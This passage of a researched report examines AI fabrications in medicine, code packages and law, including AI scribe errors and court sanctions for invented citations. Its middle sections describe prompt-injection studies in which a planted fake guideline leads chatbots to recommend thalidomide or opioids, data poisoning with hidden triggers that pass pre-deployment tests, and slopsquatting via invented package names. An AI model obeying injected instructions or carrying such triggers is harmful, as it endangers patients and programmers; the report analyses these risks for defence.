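The paper contains some inconsistencies. Its breakdown by scenario shows only one failure among the controls instead of four. It reports 33 successes out of 36 in the "extremely high-harm" scenarios, but it lists five such scenarios, which would be 45 conversations. The refusals that Lee and colleagues describe suggest that the correct figure is 42 out of 45, and that 33 out of 36 is the figure for the "high-harm" group. These inconsistencies don't affect the main result.

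The controls matter more later in the conversation. Two turns after the first unsafe recommendation, the chatbots still recommended opioids inappropriately in 18 of 36 injected conversations, but they also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of the 36 controls. The attack therefore accounted for only about 22 percentage points of the 50% success rate.

Lee and colleagues also tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models of October 2025. The injection worked in all five attempts on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while none of the 15 control conversations produced the recommendation. With only five attempts per model, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about half. All three models are now at least a year old.

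This last test assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser altered messages on their way to the model. An attacker with that much control could probably also change the answer on the screen, and so would not need to exploit the model's weakness. Instructions hidden in a web page or leaflet require much less access and work only through the model. Neither experiment tested them.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, show how much a baseline can change the picture. They gave models real patient notes, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a malicious one that aimed to discourage vaccination, combine drugs dangerously or order needless tests. These are the results for GPT-4o:

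| GPT-4o recommended | Ordinary prompt | Malicious prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | +60.2 points |
| A vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | −81.6 points |
| A CT scan | 64.2% | 90.1% | +25.9 points |
| An X-ray | 60.2% | 89.6% | +29.4 points |

With the ordinary prompt, the model already recommended a CT scan for nearly two-thirds of the patients (first column), so the 90 per cent for CT scans does not show that the attack was more successful there than for drug combinations, where the figure was 61 per cent. The starting rate matters even more for the older Llama-2 70B, which recommended a vaccine for only 8 per cent of patients with the ordinary prompt, so the malicious prompt could hardly lower the rate.

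These attacks exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions more than its tendency to invent things. PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model, best resisted the malicious prompt on drug combinations, with its rate rising only from 2.5 to 11.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues found that it was bad at following instructions. Naboulsi's citation experiment also supports this view, since post-trained models invented far more references when the prompt asked for some. Making a model better at following its user's instructions can therefore also make it easier to misuse for anyone else who can write in its prompt.

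Much of the false content in the two prompt-injection studies also comes from the attacker or is bad advice about real things. Thalidomide is a real drug, and Lee and colleagues created the fake guideline that supports it. A chatbot that cites the guideline as genuine has produced an induced fabrication, but one that recommends thalidomide without citing anything has given dangerous advice without necessarily inventing anything. Counting every successful injection as a hallucination would overstate how much of the problem could be solved by curing hallucination.

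Yang and colleagues achieved similar effects by fine-tuning models on poisoned examples. GPT-4o then recommended a dangerous drug combination for 60.2 per cent of patients, compared with 0.5 per cent after fine-tuning on clean examples. The attack requires access to the fine-tuning data and a large share of poisoned samples, so it is more likely to come from a supplier or an insider than from an outsider who only controls a website. The poisoned models mostly scored close to the clean models on medical benchmarks, though one score fell from 67.7 to 61.2 per cent, more than chance would easily explain.

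### Package names that models invent

Attackers can exploit the names of software packages that chatbots have already made up. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for the language Python or npm for JavaScript. Chatbots that write code often recommend packages, and some of these don't exist. Normally the download fails. But anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker has put malicious code there, the programmer installs it.

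Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, assume an attacker who can only query the model and upload packages. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, at least 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 per cent of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in all. The researcher Bar Lanyado had already run a test in which he registered a package name that a model had invented, and people downloaded the package and built it into other software.

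The attack was named "slopsquatting" in April 2025. According to the blog post *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the name came out of a conversation about registries' records of failed downloads. Those records could show which nonexistent packages people were trying to install, and so which names would be most valuable to an attacker.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put Spracklen's questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open DeepSeek V3.2. A revised version from November 2026 checked every package name against the live registries and found that between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent did not exist. The best commercial model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59 per cent, so the leading models have hardly improved, though DeepSeek now does about as well as its commercial rivals. Weaker models still invent far more packages.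 *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7 per cent for Python across eight models, some very small, and 11.5 per cent when the models could retrieve information first.

An attacker needs models to invent the same name repeatedly, not just to hallucinate often. The three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday would be useless to an attacker because none of them recurred. Invented package names do recur. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, which are under 5 per cent of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42 per cent. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned the same informal names from the same web pages, or may apply the same naming habits too broadly. Under either explanation, the repetition comes from training, and the attacker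 only discovers it.

*PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers can collect such names on a large scale, but there is little evidence so far that many do. Within roughly six months, people had registered packages under 25 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study, about 1 per cent. One of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some people register names to protect them. Churilov had also accidentally left the list of shared names online from April to November 2026. People registered 1 of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1 per cent of each group. The comparison could have detected only a very large effect, a rise from 1 to about 10.5 per cent, so it doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe.

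At least 23 other names had hosted malware before the models suggested them, and the registries had since removed it. These names may not be fabrications in the usual sense. A model might have learned such a name from a web page that mentioned the malicious package, in which case the attacker's package led to the suggestion, as a planted source would. Or the model might have generated a plausible name that an attacker had also thought of.

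Registration also changes what counts as a fabrication. Before an attacker registers the name, a model that recommends the package is recommending something that doesn't exist. Afterwards, the same recommendation refers to a real package and passes a check against the registry, so the measured hallucination rate could fall to zero just as the recommendation becomes dangerous. Churilov therefore judges each name by whether it existed when the model produced it. Spracklen and colleagues point out that comparing names with a list of known packages can't detect the attack. *PackMonitor* aims to eliminate package hallucinations by monitoring a model while it writes, but any defence that uses the registry as its list of valid names would let the attacker's package through.

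### What the attacker adds

Suppose people ask a system N questions, an attacker can influence a share q of them, and a given error occurs at rate b without the attacker and at rate a with one. The attacker then adds

N · q · (a − b)

errors. The vignette study measured a but not b. The prompt-injection studies measured both, but only for the error that the attack aimed at, so they can't show whether an injection also makes a model more or less likely to go wrong in other ways. None of the medical experiments estimated q. Lee and colleagues' success rate would add about nine unsafe recommendations to 10,000 conversations if attackers reached one conversation in 1,000, and about 900 if they reached one in ten.

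The formula treats all errors alike, but an attacker can choose an error that hardly ever occurs spontaneously, such as the thalidomide recommendation that no flagship model made in the control conversations. A hospital could test its chatbot on thousands of ordinary questions without seeing that error once. A low spontaneous error rate is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot will resist an attacker who chooses which error to cause.

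Attackers can also choose when a model fails. As Yang and colleagues explain, a poisoned model can behave normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker picked in advance, so it may pass every test before a hospital installs it. By contrast, testing a model on a large enough sample of real questions will expose spontaneous errors at about the rate users will encounter them, provided that neither the model nor the questions change.

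The attacker's third advantage is repetition. Several chatbots can repeat the same planted falsehood, so checking one against another may not expose it. A clinician who doubts the Penhallow trial might ask a second chatbot, which would probably not know of the trial if the first had made it up. But a planted report could mislead both, as bixonimania did with Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT. Repetition is still less distinctive of attacks than the choice of target or timing, because five models from four companies produced the same 104 package names without an attacker's involvement.

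For packages, the biggest unknown is how often anyone acts on a name that a model invents. The studies count these names in generated code, but a programmer may notice the mistake or run the code where it can do no harm. Package registries' records of failed downloads could show how often people or their software try to install invented names, and therefore how many victims an attacker could expect from registering them.

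## Medicine: which fabrications could change treatment

The harm from an invented study depends on whether a clinician acts on it, but most hallucination rates measure only how many statements are false. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tried to separate dangerous errors from the rest in orthodontics.

### Three tiers of error

Two orthodontists, Allaf and Ozcan, put 100 questions to five models in May and June 2026, without web search. Fifty-five of the questions were ordinary. Another 25 were realistic but contained an invented detail, such as a made-up bracket system listed among real ones. The last 20 were direct questions about something that doesn't exist. They then sorted the errors in the 500 responses by what might happen if a clinician acted on them.

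| Tier | Possible effect | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Changes a treatment decision | A detailed account of a treatment protocol that doesn't exist | 13.0% |
| Operational | Wastes time or money | Specifications for a bracket system that doesn't exist | 19.6% |
| Epistemic | Makes the answer harder to check | A reference that the databases don't contain | 84.0% |

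The tiers overlap because one response can contain several errors. Some kind of hallucination appeared in 449 responses (89.8 per cent), but only 65 (13.0 per cent) reached the clinical tier. The first figure is somewhat inflated because, in 78 of those 449, the only fault was a reference that the researchers' software had failed to look up, so nobody knew whether it existed. Leaving those out lowers the total to 74.2 per cent.

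| Model | Any hallucination | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

The first column mostly reflects how the models cite. Llama gave 10.8 references per response, and nearly half were missing from the databases. Claude gave 3.0, and about 16 per cent were missing.

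Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently, but only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o swap places. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 percentage points to 6, mainly because clinical errors are rarer for every model. In relative terms the gap is slightly wider, since Llama's rate is 1.4 times Claude's in the first column and 1.6 times in the second. After correcting for making ten comparisons, the researchers found no reliable difference between any two models in the clinical tier. They estimate that 100 questions gave them only a 56 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point gap, so they don't claim that the models are equally safe. The GPT-4o version they tested is from November 2024, and all five developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in September 2026.

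### Why the ordinary questions look safe

Nearly all the clinical errors came from questions with something false in them.

| Type of question | Responses | In the clinical tier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 275 | 5 (1.8%) |
| Realistic, with an invented detail | 125 | 31 (24.8%) |
| Openly about an invented thing | 100 | 29 (29.0%) |

The overall 13 per cent is an average of these rates, so it depends on how many trick questions the researchers included. An invented detail in a realistic question misled models nearly as often as a question entirely about something invented. This is consistent with the vignette study by Omar and colleagues, in which models elaborated on a nonexistent test or condition in most of the patient cases.

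The 1.8 per cent for ordinary questions is much less informative, because Allaf and Ozcan's software could label a response as an invented protocol only if the question itself contained something invented. If a model made up a dangerous protocol in reply to an ordinary question, that protocol could not put the response in the clinical tier. The five ordinary responses that did enter the tier contained four wrong numbers and one outdated claim, and the software checked for only four outdated claims. Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge that the contrast partly follows from these rules, and that the study can't show whether models invent protocols unprompted. They suggest having clinicians rate the responses without knowing which model wrote them. Those clinicians could also read the 275 ordinary responses in full to look for invented protocols that the software could not count.

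The tiers also depend on what kind of thing a model invents, regardless of how a reader uses it. Invented people, references and trials go into the epistemic tier by definition. The Penhallow trial would go there even if a clinician prescribed melatonin because of it. This rule explains why, when a question contained something invented, 70 per cent of responses about measurements and biomechanics reached the clinical tier but none of those about cases and landmark studies did.

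Allaf and Ozcan defined the tiers themselves after their main analysis, and no outside clinician rated any response. They also tested other definitions. It seems reasonable to count invented appliances as clinical errors if an orthodontist might choose one over a suitable real appliance, and doing so raises the clinical share from 13.0 to 24.8 per cent. Their broadest definition raises it to 43.6 per cent. The share of hallucinations that could affect treatment is therefore quite uncertain, though it is well below the total under any of these definitions.

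### Summaries that nobody tampered with

Summaries of medical consultations are a better guide to ordinary errors. They involve no trick questions, and a reviewer can compare every sentence with what the doctor and patient said. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations in general practice. They used 18 set-ups with 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked each sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

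The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47 per cent). They classed 84 of these (44 per cent) as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management if uncorrected. Of the 191, 43 per cent were fabrications and 30 per cent were "negations", which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the part of a note that contains instructions for colleagues and patients.

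A rate of 1.47 per cent sounds low partly because it is measured per sentence. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so up to 42 per cent of the notes could have contained a hallucination, and up to 19 per cent a major one. The true shares are lower if some notes contained several. Published rates are hard to compare partly because studies use different units. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, rates for medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent.

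Asgari and colleagues also counted omissions. GPT-4 left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, and the doctors judged 286 of these omissions (16.7 per cent) to be major. The researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, which is true of a single error. But only 84 hallucinations were major, so a hospital that eliminated every hallucination would still have most of the major errors.

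Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by a person. Their own figures work out to about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per LLM-written note. The comparison is rough because different reviewers counted the errors in the two studies, but it suggests that some of the risk would remain if doctors wrote every note themselves.

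The number of major hallucinations varied widely with the set-up, even though the model stayed the same. One version produced 4 in 25 notes. Another, which first had the model break the transcript down into separate facts, produced 25 major hallucinations, and the best version produced 1. The researchers were refining prompts for their own product, so they had an interest in a good result, and the fall from 4 to 1 could easily be luck. The rise to 25 is harder to attribute to luck, so a developer can evidently make a scribe much more dangerous while trying to improve it.

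*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to summarize 100 visits. As Artsi and colleagues recount, 42 per cent of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations, including specialist follow-ups that nobody had arranged. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but an average can hide a few dangerous errors, which a hospital most needs to find.

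Newer models may do better. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports that Grolleau and others tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on clinical summaries in 2026 and found hallucinations in 2 of 100 summaries and omissions in 25. One summary was judged capable of moderate harm. The task was different, so the drop from 42 to 2 per cent does not measure progress between models, but the results suggest that omissions may now be the larger problem.

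### AI scribes in the consulting room

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied one in use at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them, scoring each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

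| Type of error | Notes affected | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something said but misattributed or wrongly included | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3 per cent) contained at least one error in the top two grades. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly said that the patient had diabetes. One of the least harmful errors was advice on substance abuse that the doctor had never given. As in the mock consultations, hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often serious.

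The physicians were volunteers who judged notes from their own visits, usually within hours. They could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher. Omissions may be especially easy to miss, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Other evidence on scribes is less exact. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a trial in outpatient clinics in which 47 per cent of the staff surveyed had seen hallucinations, some of them about drugs, allergies or blood pressure. That figure doesn't measure how often scribes hallucinate, because someone who saw one hallucination in 500 notes counts the same as someone who saw one every day. Ontario's auditor general reported in May 2026 on tests of 20 scribes with simulated consultations. Nine fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests, and 12 recorded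 a different drug from the one prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). These figures count products, so they don't show how often each one failed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that they apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025.

Older concerns about medical transcripts centred on the step that turns speech into text. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and others reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, sometimes added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. AI scribes have since added a second step, writing a note from the transcript, and the note can be false even if the transcript is perfect. *For the record*, a 2026 review, explains that transcription aims to be faithful to what people said, while writing the note requires judgement about what is relevant and what to leave out.

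Sebastian Fox and three colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes for *One note in three* (2026) and found an error of this kind. In a test scenario described in SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), a clinician suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead. One scribe missed the change of mind and wrongly recorded that the clinician had applied the splint. Comparing the note's vocabulary with the transcript would not catch this error, because the word "spica" did come up in the conversation.

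Transcription errors haven't disappeared either. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists report that their scribe wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, which means plant care.

### A dead reference and an invented protocol

Suppose an orthodontist asks a chatbot how long a teenager should wear a retainer. The chatbot gives standard advice but adds a fabricated reference. She loses five minutes because she can't find the reference and has to check the advice against a guideline, which it matches.

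The next day she asks what forces to use under the "Halvard protocol", a name she thinks she heard on a course. No such protocol exists, but the chatbot gives her a schedule of forces. She follows it for six months, and because the forces are too high, the roots of the patient's front teeth shorten permanently.

Neither case involves an attacker, and the harm would have been the same if someone had planted both fabrications. How much harm each one did depended on what she did with the answer, whether she discovered the error in time, and whether anyone could undo the result.

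The severity scales mostly measure how much a fabrication affects what people do. The retainer advice would have been the same without the invented reference, whereas the forces were themselves fabricated. The type of fabrication is only a rough guide to its effect. An invented reference usually matters less than an invented dose, but it can change treatment if it persuades a doctor to adopt advice she would otherwise have rejected. A false detail can also sit in a record for years before it affects anything. A false note that "the patient has diabetes" might not change how a sore ankle is treated today, but it might greatly change the treatment chosen by the next doctor who reads it.

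Asgari et al. and Taylor et al. graded errors by what could happen if nobody corrected them, so their figures assume that checking has failed and leave out the chance of detection. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir et al., 2026) adapts an engineering method called FMECA to AI-written clinical text. FMECA usually scores each way a system can fail by its severity, its frequency and how likely people are to detect it.

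The most dangerous fabrications may be the ones that look most ordinary. Absurd errors, such as plant care advice in a cardiology draft, are easy to detect. The same clinic also caught a draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy, which was outside the cardiologists' field. An instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, is much harder to notice because it looks like something a doctor would write. One of the Davis physicians gave this error the top severity score.

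There is little evidence on how often doctors catch such errors. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use scribes, notes that published studies mostly measure time saved and workload, and don't test whether reviewers find the mistakes. At Davis, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9 per cent) unedited. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, and a doctor can read a note carefully without editing it, so this figure isn't the rate at which doctors miss errors. A hospital could measure that rate by putting known errors into draft notes for mock patients and counting how many its doctors correct.

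The cause of a fabrication affects who is in a position to notice it. An orthodontist who asks about the Halvard protocol already believes that it exists, so a confident answer confirms her mistake. Someone who receives an invented protocol in answer to a neutral question has more reason to wonder why she has never heard of it. The people most likely to ask questions with false premises, like those in Allaf and Ozcan's study, are therefore among the least likely to spot a bad answer, a risk that the study's tiers leave out. Asking a second chatbot may not help much, since the five models tended to fail on the same questions, though part of that pattern comes from the coding rules, under which most questions could hardly produce a clinical error. Planted sources are also hard to detect, because they pass the kind of check that exposed the dead reference.

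How much harm remains after someone finds an error depends on whether its effects can be reversed. A receptionist can cancel an unnecessary blood test, but a doctor who stops a drug can't always reverse its effects. On the harm scale that Asgari and colleagues use, a severe injury to one patient counts as "considerable" if doctors expect recovery in the short term, and as "major" if they don't. Correcting a medical record may also be hard, because other clinics may already have copied the false entry or acted on it.

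An error can be harmless because it changes nothing that anyone does, because a reader catches it, or because someone can reverse what follows. None of these applies when a doctor trusts an invented protocol and follows it through an irreversible treatment.

### What has happened to patients

Most of the harm in these studies is hypothetical. Allaf and Ozcan exposed no patients to the models' answers, and Asgari and colleagues and the Ontario testers used simulated consultations. The Davis notes were about real patients, but the physicians graded the harm each draft could have done if nobody had corrected it.

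Healthwatch England, which represents users of the National Health Service (NHS), began looking into AI scribes after patients complained of errors in their records, according to its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a case in which an AI tool wrongly recorded a brain or spinal condition by leaving out one word. The patient's MRI result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the tool recorded demyelination. The patient, who worked for the NHS, queried the result and the hospital corrected it. She described the experience as very traumatizing.

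This was a source-contradicting hallucination, like the "negations" in the mock consultations. The hospital could restore the missing word but could not undo the distress. Asgari and colleagues' scale counts psychological trauma as harm, and gives severe trauma to one patient the same rating as a severe injury with a quick recovery. The patient caught the error, but someone without medical training might have accepted the diagnosis.

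Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool produced false diagnoses for an NHS patient. A clinician was supposed to review the tool's output, but the general practice appears not to have dealt with the errors before they entered the patient's record.

Ontario's procurement minister, Stephen Crawford, told reporters that the hallucinations the auditor found came from testing, not real visits, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. Officials also said they had received no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes in the province, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. Scribes are probably not causing frequent, obvious injuries, since some of those would have been reported. Less obvious harm would be reported only if someone noticed that a sentence in the record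 was false, connected it with what happened to the patient and traced it to the scribe. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that regulators in England treat none of the 27 scribes in use there as a medical device, which may make such incidents harder to count.

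## Law: invented authorities and who answers for them

Fabrications in court are better documented than those in hospitals, because judges publish their reasons for punishing them. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that relied on at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they at first stood by the decisions and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge in the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, as Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

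Nobody had to tamper with ChatGPT for it to invent citations. Legal citations follow a fixed format, which makes them easy for a model to imitate, and post-trained models tend to supply sources when asked. Only a lawyer or litigant can file a document in court, and judges hold that person responsible for the citations in it.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The list also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The June figure in this table comes from The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the August figure from Mondaq (2026), and the October figure from the legal-data company Vaquill (2026).

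| Date in 2026 | Decisions on the list |
|---|---|
| 17 May | 1,455 |
| June | About 1,600, from 35 countries |
| 11 August | 1,870 |
| 10 October | 2,184 |

The October total includes 1,492 decisions from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Some entries record a warning but no punishment. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 lawyer entries carried a professional sanction. Among the 158 that recorded a payment, the median was $3,000.

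None of these figures is a hallucination rate. A case gets onto the list only if someone notices the fabrication, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds the decision. Suppose people file a million AI-assisted documents in a year and 1 per cent cite an invented case. If judges notice and write about a tenth of those 10,000 documents, and half of the decisions reach Charlotin, the list grows by 500. If judges notice and write about twice as many the next year, it grows by 1,000, even though neither the models nor the lawyers are any worse. Researchers could get closer to a rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, but they would still have to work out which filings AI had helped to write.

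The trend is also unclear. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Yet Charlotin's list grew by about 4.8 entries a day between mid-May and mid-August and by 5.2 a day over the next two months. Both can be true if the research counted cases by decision date, because many new entries concern older decisions. Late additions would also mean that the counts for the most recent quarters were too low. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) gives a separate count for Canada that shows no decline, with 104 decisions in all of 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

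### The "hallucination mechanisms" defence

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* is a trademark dispute in a federal court in New York. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for Affable, one of the defendants, asked the court to dismiss the claims against it. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist, and some of the real ones did not contain the words he quoted. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, spotted the errors and asked Feldman to withdraw the brief. When Feldman didn't, MacMull told the court.

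Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. He replied that the errors "resulted from sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms rather than intentional misconduct", according to Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute*. In his reply, he also misquoted *Mata v. Avianca*, using words from an article about the case. Two weeks before the hearing, he submitted another brief, which cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*.

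In her opinion of 5 February 2026 in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla accepted Feldman's explanation that AI hallucination had produced the fake cases in the first brief. It was the only one of his explanations for them that she believed. She punished him anyway, because the duty he had breached was his own. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. At a minimum, this means reading the cases. Feldman admitted that he had not fully checked his citations, and said he had put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. Failla held that he would have broken the rule even if everything he told her had been true.

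Failla still had to find bad faith, because judges in her circuit need more than carelessness to impose sanctions on their own initiative. The hallucination defence probably hurt Feldman on this point. Bad faith can include "conscious avoidance", which means choosing not to confirm something one knows is very probably true. Failla found that Feldman either knew that using AI as he did would produce faulty citations or was aware of a high probability that it would. As more lawyers learn that models make up cases without any interference, it becomes harder for any of them to claim surprise.

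Even if a model rarely invents citations, a brief with many citations can be likely to contain a fake. If each citation had a 2 per cent chance of being invented, independently of the others, a brief with 60 citations would have a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one fake. The evidence about what Feldman knew is weakest for the first brief, which he filed before anyone had warned him. Both MacMull and the judge had warned him by the time he filed the other two documents.

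Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. She called this an extraordinary step and said Feldman's continuous pattern of behaviour was a significant reason for it. In October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work. National Law Review (2026) reports that she had cut the fees by 10 per cent, largely because Feldman worked alone and had limited means.

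Other courts have also punished lawyers less for using AI than for failing to check its output and for what they did after being caught. In December 2025, an Illinois court imposed $60,000 in sanctions on a firm and one of its lawyers. According to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, the judge considered the most serious misconduct to be what the lawyers did after they had had time to discover and disclose the errors. In a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, a lawyer argued that 90 per cent of the citations were accurate. The court was unimpressed and fined the lawyer $5,000 for the hallucinations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

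Penalties vary widely, however. In a bankruptcy appeal before the Seventh Circuit, a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of erroneous and hallucinated citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

### Careless and hostile filings

Feldman presumably wanted real cases, because the invented ones did not help his client. The LiveVideo litigation, in the same New York court, was more hostile. Judge Ho found that the suit was part of a yearslong pattern of vexatious litigation, meaning suits brought to harass. The plaintiff filed a flurry of motions even after the judge had restricted him from filing more. Nearly all showed signs of AI fabrication, such as nonexistent cases and leftover prompts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026). In June 2026 the judge found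 bad faith and awarded the defendants $85,056.

The judge gave three reasons for penalizing the motions: they cited invented cases, broke his earlier order, and repeated arguments the court had already rejected. The invented cases helped show that the plaintiff had no real legal basis for the motions, but the plaintiff would have been in trouble even without them.

Whether such conduct turns a model's error into an attack depends partly on what the person wants. A careless lawyer wants a real case and doesn't check whether the model has supplied one. A litigant who wants to harass may not care whether the cases are real, because the other side has to spend money answering the motion either way. Fake cases can cost the other side more, since someone has to establish that they don't exist. A deliberate deceiver prefers a fake case because no real one supports the deceiver's argument.

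Only the deceiver clearly fits the security definition of an attacker, though the harasser comes close by benefiting from the model's mistakes. Feldman misused AI, as Failla put it, but he did not attack anything. In all three situations the model may have produced the same spontaneous fabrication in reply to the same ordinary request, and the hostility lies in what the person does with it.

A judge who sees only the citation can't tell these people apart. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, the lawyer Tricia Lindsay denied that any person had helped her, and blamed typing errors and legal databases for her nonexistent cases. The judge thought the only plausible explanations were that someone had deliberately invented the cases or that an AI system had. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reports that he concluded it was AI, and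 that he found bad faith partly because she avoided his questions and later filed more false citations. The barrister Matthew Lee, who tracks British cases, also thinks a few may involve deliberate attempts to mislead. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, he attributes others to misunderstanding, poor supervision or pressure to produce something that looks authoritative.

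Whether a filer is careless or hostile matters most for prevention. A program that flags suspicious citations would help a careless lawyer who runs it before filing. A hostile litigant has no reason to run it, so courts and opponents also need to check the citations they receive.

### From wasted hours to a false ruling

The harm is mildest when an opponent catches the fake. As a rough guide to the expense, MacMull asked for $43,086.59 in fees and costs, including the time he spent preparing the claim. The fabrication may not affect the result. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a lawyer's motion, fined him $1,000 and still granted part of what he asked for. Charlotin told AFP, which wrote the Straits Times article, that some lawyers win despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

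Affable suffered much more, though Feldman's invented cases did not deceive the judge. The company lost as a sanction for the filings. Failla relied on an old rule that a lawyer's acts bind the client, so Affable bore the consequences of Feldman's failure to check the cases. Its likely remedy is to sue Feldman for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). That might recover some of the money, but only if Feldman or an insurer can pay.

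A Georgia trial court refused to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. Shahid wanted it reopened because her husband had served the papers by public notice and, she said, had not tried hard enough to find her. Judge Watkins (2025) explains in *Shahid v. Esaam* that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited the same two cases earlier and appeared to have prepared the order herself. In Lynch's appeal brief, 11 of the 15 citations were either hallucinated or irrelevant, including one that supported a request for her own fees.

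The appeals court cancelled the order in June 2025, about 20 months after Shahid's petition, and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed. It made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the brief. The case is therefore strong evidence that a court relied on nonexistent law, but weaker evidence that a language model invented it.

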